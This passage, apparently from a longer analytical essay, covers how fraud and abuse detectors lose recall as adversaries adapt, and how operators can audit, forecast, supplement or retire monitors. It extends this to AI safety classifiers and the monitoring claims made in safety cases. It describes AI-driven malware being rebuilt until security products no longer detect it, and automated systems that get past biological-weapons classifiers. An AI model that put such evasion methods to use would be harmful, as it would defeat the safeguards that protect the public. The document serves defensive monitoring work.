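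Secrecy can also harm honest users who are trying to meet a requirement. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can even increase the operator's errors. If loan applicants have to guess the rule, some qualified ones misjudge what it requires and fail to meet it. Applicants who adjust their details tend to end up close to where they think the boundary is, so a small mistake about the rule can affect many people. In an experiment with loan requests, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer other cases to learn from.

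This objection matters more for appeals and identity checks, where honest users need to know what to do, than for a fraud monitor that most of them never think about. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that publishing part of a rule can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. A service could, for example, explain which documents will restore a blocked account but not which behaviour led to the block.

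### Randomised decisions

Choosing rules at random can make evasion unprofitable even if adversaries know all the rules. Suppose a fraudster gains $40 by getting past a service that has two rules, one based on wording and one on the payment card, and each rule costs $25 to satisfy. If the service always uses the same rule, the fraudster spends $25 to gain $40. If it picks a rule at random for each account, a fraudster who satisfies only one rule spends $25 for a half chance of gaining $40, which is worth $20 on average. Satisfying both rules costs $50. The fraudster can expect to lose money either way, and so gives up.

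This works only if each rule costs between $20 and $40 to satisfy. If the cost is lower, the fraudster satisfies both, and if it is higher, a fixed rule is enough. Geary and Gouk found this pattern in data on card fraud, consumer credit and house prices. Choosing at random between two decision trees was more accurate than using the best single tree, but only at intermediate costs. The largest gains were 8 to 15 percentage points, each measured on a single split of the data. Adding more trees brought little further benefit.

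They also prove that the best random mixture is never worse than the best fixed rule, since always using one rule counts as a mixture. But an operator still has to find a good mixture, and in one of their tests the mixture they selected did worse than the single tree.

Vorobeychik and Li are less favourable to randomising. In their models, a defender facing targeted attacks should choose between two detectors with equal probability, but one facing indiscriminate attacks should usually use the more accurate detector. Good detectors also tend to agree, so randomising between them hides little from an attacker. If two detectors are each wrong in at most 5% of cases, they disagree in at most 10%. An attacker who copies one of them can then correctly predict the output of a detector picked at random from the two at least 95% of the time.

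Randomising means treating identical honest users differently, which is hard to justify to the one who gets blocked. It also fails if fraudsters can easily retry. For example, someone who has reworded their messages once can open ten accounts and expect to keep about five. A growing number of short-lived accounts with the same wording would be a sign of this. The service can reduce the problem by applying the same random draw to all accounts it can link to one person.

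### Delayed enforcement

An operator can also detect harmful activity at once but delay the ban, so that attackers learn less about how they were detected. According to *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, attackers learn from repeated attempts on a firewall but not from surveillance they don't know about.

DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues tested this on Instagram in *Following Their Footsteps* (2018). They studied five businesses that sold likes and followers. Customers gave the businesses their passwords, and the businesses used the accounts to follow other people and like their posts. For six weeks, the researchers set a daily limit based mainly on normal use. Instagram blocked any follows above the limit in one group of accounts, removed them a day later in a second group and left a third alone.

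The businesses reacted to the blocks immediately, cutting their follows to just below the limit and then testing the limit. They did not react to the delayed removals, even when Instagram extended them to 90% of the customers' accounts for a week. When Instagram kept blocking likes for several more months, all the businesses moved their likes to other networks, where the block did not apply. One business eventually stopped accepting payments.

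The businesses may have missed the delayed removals partly because they lost less from them. Three of the businesses followed strangers in the hope that some would follow back. Instagram removed these follows a day after the strangers were notified, so any follow-backs from that day presumably stayed. This can't be the whole explanation, because businesses that sold follows directly didn't react either.

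Harm continues while a service waits to block accounts. Suppose each new fraudulent account would be used to defraud two people a day for 30 days, and the detector recognises 80% of these accounts when they open. Immediate blocking leaves an average of 12 victims per account. If fraudsters then adapt and recall falls to 20%, the average rises to 48. Blocking after three days leaves 16.8 victims per account, assuming that fraudsters learn nothing from the delayed blocks. If the service retrains the detector every 30 days, the three-day delay leads to fewer victims whenever fraudsters would adapt to immediate blocking in less than 26 days. A two-week delay does so only if they would adapt in less than about 11 days.

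Delaying enforcement works better against harm the operator can undo, such as fake follows, than against stolen money. A payment company could instead hold suspicious payouts for a few days, but it would also have to hold many ordinary ones so that fraudsters can't tell from a hold that they were flagged. If adversaries change their activity soon after each wave of bans, the delay has stopped working.

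Adversaries can also learn how enforcement works when it is frequent. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Chile, where selling hake is illegal each September. Some vendors hid their hake or put it on ice and said it was from August. Predictable inspections were ineffective, and more frequent inspections backfired because vendors learned the routine sooner. Less frequent, unpredictable inspections greatly reduced sales.

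Undercover customers can help measure hidden activity online as well as among street vendors. In the vendor study, researchers sent undercover shoppers to ask for hake because vendors had reason to hide their sales from officials. DeKoven and colleagues similarly signed up their own accounts as customers of the Instagram businesses. Both methods find activity that the monitor misses, so they can reveal a fall in recall that would not appear in the monitor's own records.

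### Identity checks, vetted access and provenance

If refitting fails on every signal the service has, the service needs new data that separates adversaries from legitimate users. It can ask users for something that most legitimate users have but that adversaries find hard to get. Having it can safely lower a user's suspicion score as long as it stays hard to fake.

Suppose the example service asks everyone to verify their identity. If 98% of legitimate users pass and 20% of fraudsters pass with stolen documents, the new signal has a TV of 0.78. But the service can't just ban everyone who is unverified, because that group would contain 800 fraudsters and 19,980 legitimate users, some of whom lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

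The burden is much smaller if the service checks only the accounts its detector flags. It checks 9,990 legitimate users, and about 200 of them fail at the same 2% rate. The 750 flagged fraudsters have to find an identity that passes or leave. The 250 that the detector missed face no check, so this version still depends on the old signals.

The strength of the signal depends on the market in stolen credentials. If a verified account brings in $40, fraudsters will keep buying them at $30 but stop at $50. If the price falls until 70% of fraudsters have one, TV drops to 0.28. The operator can raise fraudsters' costs by banning stolen identities quickly, so that each one earns less before the fraudster has to replace it.

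Real users may also lend their accounts. One of the Instagram businesses had more than a million active users, all of whom had given it their passwords. An identity check would not have stopped this, because the account holders were real people. When verification starts to fail, a larger share of victims' reports and chargebacks will involve verified accounts.

With vetted access, an operator offers a risky function only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This suits requests whose purpose isn't clear from their content, such as questions about how a software flaw works. Checks take staff time and can exclude honest people without a recognised employer, such as students and independent researchers. An approved customer can also resell access or lose control of the account, so the operator still has to monitor use for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in the volume or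 range of one customer's requests.

Signed provenance applies the same idea to content. A camera or publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, and anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Forging the signature requires the signer's private key. A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true, since someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

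A missing signature is only weak evidence that an item is fake until most genuine items have one. If 5% of genuine photographs and no fake ones carry a signature, the total variation distance between the two groups on this signal is only 0.05. Treating unsigned photographs as suspicious would mostly penalise people with older cameras or software that strips the signature. A fake item with a valid signature would mean that someone had stolen a key or tricked a signer.

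### Limiting what undetected activity earns

Some harmful activity will still look legitimate, so *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) recommends combining detection with measures such as extra checks, less informative answers and a limit on how much information a service gives out. Such limits work whatever causes the decay, because they don't depend on identifying the adversary.

The same study proposes measuring detectors by how much an adversary obtains before the alarm, and it counts a missed adversary as getting everything. Suppose distillers each want 1,000 answers from an AI service. One detector catches 90% of the distillers, but only after each has obtained 900 answers. Another catches 50% of them after 100 answers. The distillers obtain 910 answers on average under the first detector and 550 under the second, even though the first has higher recall. A limit of 300 answers per account would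 reduce these averages to 300 and 200.

Lower earnings also give adversaries less reason to adapt. In the two-signal example, both signals kept more of their separability when an undetected account was worth 10 than when it was worth 20. Heavier penalties can give those who carry on more reason to adapt. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models an adversary who adapts if the expected fall in the probability of detection is larger than the cost of adapting divided by the penalty. With a penalty of $1,000, spending $50 on evasion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of detection by more than 5 percentage points. Doubling the penalty to $2,000 halves that threshold to 2.5 points. Heavy penalties may still be worthwhile if they deter enough people from starting.

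Limits mostly inconvenience honest heavy users, such as small businesses that write to many customers. Operators can reduce this by raising the limit as an account gets older or passes further checks. Adversaries can respond by spreading their activity over more accounts, keeping each just below the limit. A cluster of accounts just under the limit and a rise in new registrations suggest that the limit has stopped reducing total harm.

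### Matching the response to the diagnosis

Several of the diagnoses in the table can apply at once. If the harm is serious, an operator can limit what accounts earn while it investigates the cause.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | First response | Sign that the response is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated detector, natural drift | Refitting restores recall, which also fell where the detector only recorded scores | Regular retraining on new labels | Each refitted detector has lower recall than the last |
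| Outdated detector, adversarial drift | Refitting restores recall, but it falls again soon after each release | Retraining on new cases and simulated disguises; delayed enforcement if the harm is reversible | New disguises succeed in the operator's own tests |
| Adversaries add harmless features | Missed cases still contain the incriminating features | Monotone detector | Missed cases no longer contain those features |
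| One signal has lost its separability | Refitting fails on that signal but works on others | Signals that are expensive to change; counts over longer periods | The same harm is spread over more accounts |
| All available signals have lost their separability | Refitting fails despite enough accurate labels and several types of model | Identity checks, vetted access or signed provenance; limits on earnings | More harm comes from verified accounts |
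| Legitimate activity has changed | A frozen detector's false positive rate rises | Retraining on recent legitimate activity | False positives stay high after retraining |
| Lower base rate | Precision falls while recall and the false positive rate stay the same | Stricter threshold or cheaper reviews | Recall becomes too low to justify the reviews |

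## Judging how long a monitor can be relied on

Choosing among these defences depends on knowing the detector's recall. A service can't estimate recall well from its own records, because nobody labels the harmful accounts that the detector misses.

Suppose the example service counts an account as harmful if its reviewers confirm a flag or if a user reports it. In January the detector flags 750 of the 1,000 harmful accounts, and users report 50 of the 250 it missed. The service knows of 800 harmful accounts, so it measures recall as 750/800, or 94%. By June the fraudsters have adapted, and the detector flags only 500 of 1,000. The 500 it misses are less conspicuous than the earlier ones, so users report just 35 of them, and measured recall is 500/535, or 93%. True recall has fallen from 75% to 50%, while measured recall has fallen by less than one percentage point.

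Retraining doesn't solve this, because the new detector learns from the same labels. It gets better at recognising the kinds of fraud the service already catches, and its score on held-out labelled cases goes up.

### Random audits at a low base rate

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged accounts. In January the service has 989,260 unflagged accounts, of which 250 are harmful, or about one in 4,000. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 of them and find three harmful ones. Scaling up gives an estimate of 297 missed accounts and a recall of 72%, which is close to the truth. But because the count is only three, the 95% range runs from about 60 to 870 missed accounts, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 92%.

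Detecting a change in the number of missed accounts takes even more work. Reviewers have to examine about 36,000 accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 250 to 500, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At five minutes each, that takes 3,000 hours.

The service can save effort by auditing mainly the accounts that scored just below the threshold. The looser threshold from the start of the example would flag another 40,122 accounts, 162 of them harmful. If reviewers spend 8,000 of their 10,000 checks on this band, they should find about 32 harmful accounts, enough to estimate the band's total to within about a third. If they spread the other 2,000 checks over the remaining 949,138 accounts, they will probably find nothing, which would still be consistent with about 1,400 missed harmful accounts. Auditing by score therefore works well for accounts just below the threshold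 but is weakest against fraudsters who have learned to look ordinary.

Audits also assume that reviewers can recognise harmful accounts. The Twitter users in Cresci and colleagues' experiment recognised only 24% of the newer spambots. When harmful accounts are rare, wrongly flagging legitimate ones matters just as much. A reviewer who wrongly flags one legitimate account in 1,000 would add ten false cases to the three real ones, so a second person should check every case an audit finds.

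### Planted cases and outside reports

Planted test cases avoid the problem of a low base rate because the operator creates the harmful activity and knows where it is. If staff set up 200 accounts that behave like fraudsters and the detector flags 150, recall on those accounts is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The result applies to real fraud only if the planted accounts resemble what fraudsters do now. If staff copy last year's fraud and fraudsters have since changed their methods, the test won't show how well the detector catches current fraud.

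Victims and other companies can report harm that the detector missed, but their reports arrive too late and are too incomplete to measure recall directly. The trend in these reports is more useful. If complaints about unflagged accounts are rising and users' reporting habits haven't changed, the detector is probably missing more harm.

Other companies also see only part of the problem. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes four attackers that the security company CrowdStrike traced between May and August. CrowdStrike could watch the attackers' AI agents at work because all four had left their attack software in publicly accessible folders, so its findings may not apply to more careful attackers.

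### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A service can do the same with two lists of harmful accounts. Suppose the detector finds 500, users independently report 100, and 50 accounts are on both lists. The detector found half of the accounts that users reported, so it presumably found half of all harmful accounts (a recall of 50%). The estimated total is 500 × 100/50 = 1,000.

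The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more or less likely to be on the other. Fraud often violates this assumption, because activity that the detector misses can also be hard for victims to notice. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 harmful accounts are easy to notice and 500 are hard to notice. The detector finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while users report 18% and 2%. The lists still contain 500 and 100 accounts, but now 82 are on both. The estimated total falls to 610, so estimated recall is 82%, while true recall is 50%.

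Recall can also look worse than it is if the service bans accounts before anyone can report them, because this makes the overlap between the lists too small. Estimating recall separately for different kinds of fraud reduces the overestimate, and comparing the lists before enforcement reduces the underestimate. The accounts also have to come from the same period, since a fraudster who arrived after the detector's list was made could not have been on it.

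### Forecasting recall between updates

Once an operator has a believable starting figure, it can estimate how much protection the detector provides until the next update. The simplest forecast assumes that recall halves at regular intervals. If recall is R₀ just after an update, halves every h months and the service updates every T months, then

average recall = R₀ · h/(T ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

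The table uses a starting recall of 80%.

| Recall halves every | Average with quarterly updates | Average with monthly updates | Average with weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| Month | 34% | 58% | 74% |
| Week | 9% | 25% | 58% |

Moving from quarterly to monthly updates adds 8 percentage points of recall if recall halves every six months, and 24 if it halves every month. An operator should therefore estimate the rate of decay before paying for more frequent updates. Two measurements of a frozen detector's recall are enough for a rough estimate. In the malware comparison, the frozen detector's recall fell from 80% to 35% in eleven months, a halving time of about nine months.

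The forecast also shows when a detector's recall will fall to the minimum the service needs. If that minimum is 60%, a detector that starts at 80% reaches it after h · log₂(80/60) months, where h is the number of months recall takes to halve. That is about two and a half months if recall halves every six months, and less than two weeks if it halves every month.

Exponential decay is only an assumption. It implies the same proportional loss every month, but DREBIN's decay on Android malware was uneven and reversed for a while. Decay may also level off if the remaining signals are too difficult for adversaries to change. And the formula assumes that every update restores recall to 80%. If successive updates restore it to 80%, then 75%, then 70%, the signals may be losing separability as well, and the forecast will be too optimistic.

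### Sudden failures

A monitor can also fail without decaying first, for example when fraudsters obtain a copy of its rules or a software update removes data it needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

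The classifiers' logs contained none of the affected traffic, so no statistic computed from them could have revealed the gap. The classifiers could have had excellent recall on all other traffic. A planted request on the contractor platforms would have exposed the gap on the first day.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

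Checking everything was the right choice for such rare events, because a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would very probably have missed all 62 transcripts. But staff reviewed only the transcripts that the model had flagged, so the finding depends on the model's recall. The deliberate tests could serve as planted cases, since the share that Sonnet 5 flagged would show how much it tends to miss. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps had become more likely, and it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

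More frequent retraining would not have helped. If a monitor fails completely once every two years and staff test it every quarter, each failure goes unnoticed for a month and a half on average. If they plant a test case every day, that falls to half a day. The two kinds of failure therefore need separate schedules, with quick tests every day to confirm that the monitor is running and more laborious ones less often to measure recall.

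### Comparing the speeds of the two sides

How fast recall decays depends partly on how quickly adversaries can test and change their methods. Suppose they need 2 days to get past a new rule and defenders replace the rule every 14 days. Each rule then works for 2 days out of 14, or about 14% of the time. If defenders replace the rule every 4 days instead, it works half of the time. If both sides become ten times faster than in the original example, the share stays at 14%, so faster updates help only if defenders speed up more than adversaries do.

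The time defenders take to replace a rule has to include the time they take to notice that adversaries are evading it. If adversaries evade a rule after 2 days, defenders notice 12 days later, and writing a new rule takes another 14 days, each rule stays in place for 28 days and works for 2 of them, or 7% of the time. Software that writes new rules instantly would raise this only to 14%, because each rule would still be useless during the 12 days before anyone noticed the evasion.

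This comparison assumes that all adversaries get past the rule at the same time and that the rule catches nothing afterwards. In practice, the rule keeps catching adversaries who haven't adapted, so the share best describes protection against the fastest ones. Columbus quotes CrowdStrike as saying that AI agents are making basic hacking skills widely available. If so, fewer adversaries may be slow to adapt.

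Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one adversary that adapts quickly, an espionage group it links to Russia, which targeted more than 20 organisations. The group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected, and the group then prepared it for use in live operations. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Some of the group's malware was also designed to block security updates on victims' computers, which would prevent new detection rules from reaching them.

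Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. A new detection used to force attackers to spend time and money rebuilding their tools. Now, "at least in theory", capable attackers can get past detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

The case supports the direction of this claim but doesn't establish that attackers are now faster. Anthropic could observe how the group used its models, which is unusually direct evidence about the attackers. But the case study doesn't report how much time or money each rebuild took, or how long security companies needed to detect the new version. Without both times, nobody can calculate what share of the time a detection worked.

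The claim is also strongest for detectors that recognise a particular file. Rebuilding the malware changes the file, so the detector becomes outdated. But the group still had to steal passwords and copy whole mailboxes, and those actions may remain separable from ordinary use however often the malware changes. The group could test its malware only against defences it knew about, and it apparently failed to hide from Anthropic, which disrupted its use of Claude.

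Columbus reports that in another attack, an AI agent inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation switched tactics within 29 seconds of being blocked by security controls. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. At that speed, a human who has to approve each response may be too slow to contain an intrusion. The 29 seconds is not an estimate of how long a new detector will last, because trying another route after a block is easier than making malware undetectable. Security teams have long measured "breakout time", the time an intruder needs to move from the first compromised machine to others, and they now disagree about what should replace it. One candidate is the time needed to revoke an AI agent's access.

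Defenders are automating too. Tarre (2026), in *Prophet launches AI Detection Engineer for security teams*, describes a product whose AI agents look for gaps in a company's detection, write new rules and check them against past investigations. Mitiga's *Turning an Attacker's Toolkit on Our Own Detections* presents a similar system that also attacks its own draft rules, with people still involved. Both are accounts of commercial products, and it is hard to find public measurements of how long such systems take to turn a missed attack into a working rule. Checking rules against past investigations is also limited by missing labels, because unnoticed attacks were never investigated.

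The evidence on how fast defenders can find weaknesses is better. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* on an automated system that tries to get past the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with human participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

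This shortens the defenders' testing, but they still have to fix what they find. An attacker with a similar system and the same freedom to test would presumably also need only a day or two, although a real attacker risks losing an account with every failed attempt. A complete defensive cycle can take about ten weeks, which is how long the AI-text detector Pangram remained outdated after GPT 5.4 came out. Anthropic aims to automate investigations of some cyberattacks by January 2027, which could help defenders notice evasion sooner.

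### When to keep, supplement or retire a monitor

A service can rely on a monitor alone if it expects the monitor's recall, measured with recent audits and adaptive tests, to stay above the required minimum until the next update. The lower end of the margin of error should also be above that minimum. In the 10,000-account audit above, estimated recall was 72% but the lower end was 46%, so a service that needs 60% couldn't yet rely on the detector.

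If updates restore a monitor's recall but recall falls below the minimum before the next update, the monitor needs support from other signals or limits on what undetected accounts can do. The same applies if most of its recall comes from one signal that adversaries could easily change, even if they haven't done so yet.

Retiring a detector makes sense when refitting no longer helps and the remaining detections aren't worth their cost. Suppose each review costs the example service $2 and each harmful account it catches would have caused $40 of harm. At a recall of 75%, the detector prevents $30,000 of harm for $21,480 in reviews. At 50%, it prevents $20,000 of harm for $20,980. It breaks even at a recall of about 53%, though a stricter threshold might keep it worthwhile below that.

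This calculation leaves out deterrence. A rule against high message rates may catch almost nobody because fraudsters send fewer messages to avoid it, which still reduces harm. If the service removes the rule, they can send more messages again. Before retiring a monitor, the operator should switch it off for a random share of accounts while still recording the signal. If harm doesn't rise among those accounts, removing the monitor everywhere is probably safe, although fraudsters may take a while to notice the change.

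A monitor can be worth running even if it isn't good enough to support a claim of safety. A detector that stops 30% of fraud at little expense is useful, but it doesn't justify offering a riskier service.

### Monitoring in safety arguments

AI companies cite monitoring as a reason why releasing a capable model is acceptable. A company making this argument should state the date of the test, whether the testers could adapt to the monitor, the monitor's recall at the threshold in use, an expiry date, and what happens if the monitor fails. The case of the contractor platforms shows that the company should also state which traffic the monitor covers.

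For example, a company might report that its monitor covers all customer and contractor traffic. On 1 October, after two weeks of adapting to the monitor's decisions, the company's testers made 200 harmful requests. The monitor caught 80% of them, with a margin of error of about 6 points, at a threshold that flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. The company needs recall of at least 60% and expects recall to halve every six months, so it relies on the result only until 15 December, or until someone publishes a working evasion method, if that happens sooner. After that, only vetted customers can use the risky function until the monitor passes a new test.

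Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers part of this list. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

| Item | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|
| Date of test | Risk Reports every three to six months, each describing the situation at most 30 days before publication |
| Adaptive testing | Attacks by its own testers, bug bounties and threat intelligence |
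| Recall at the threshold in use | A discussion of how effective the safeguards are, but no required recall figure |
| Expiry date | None for individual test results, though each new report updates the assessment |
| Fallback | No set response to a failed classifier, though Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" to improve safety |
| Coverage | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones, but no required list of the traffic that classifiers cover |

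The framework is strongest on adaptive testing. The classifiers are only one layer of protection. Anthropic's February Risk Report also lists later review of conversations, access controls and rapid response, which might limit the harm if a classifier failed.

The timing of Anthropic's risk reports is a weaker point. The August report described the situation on 15 July, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". Just before the next report is due, the information could be seven months old. If a monitor's recall started at 80% and halved every six months without updates, it would have fallen to 36% by then. Anthropic also promises extra reports between the regular ones, but only for new models that are much more capable or risky, not for new ways of evading the classifiers.

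Anthropic warned in a 2025 report that the effectiveness of its safeguards might shift, and it says in its current roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is reasonable, because no operator can promise what recall will be after adversaries adapt. But a company can still state what recall was on a given date and when it will stop relying on that number.

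Publishing recall figures could help attackers choose where to focus, and Anthropic withholds some details of its protections for this reason. It could give the figures to outside reviewers instead. Its policy requires external review of a nearly unredacted version of a report only if the report both covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from the public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but according to The Next Web it had not requested one for the August report.
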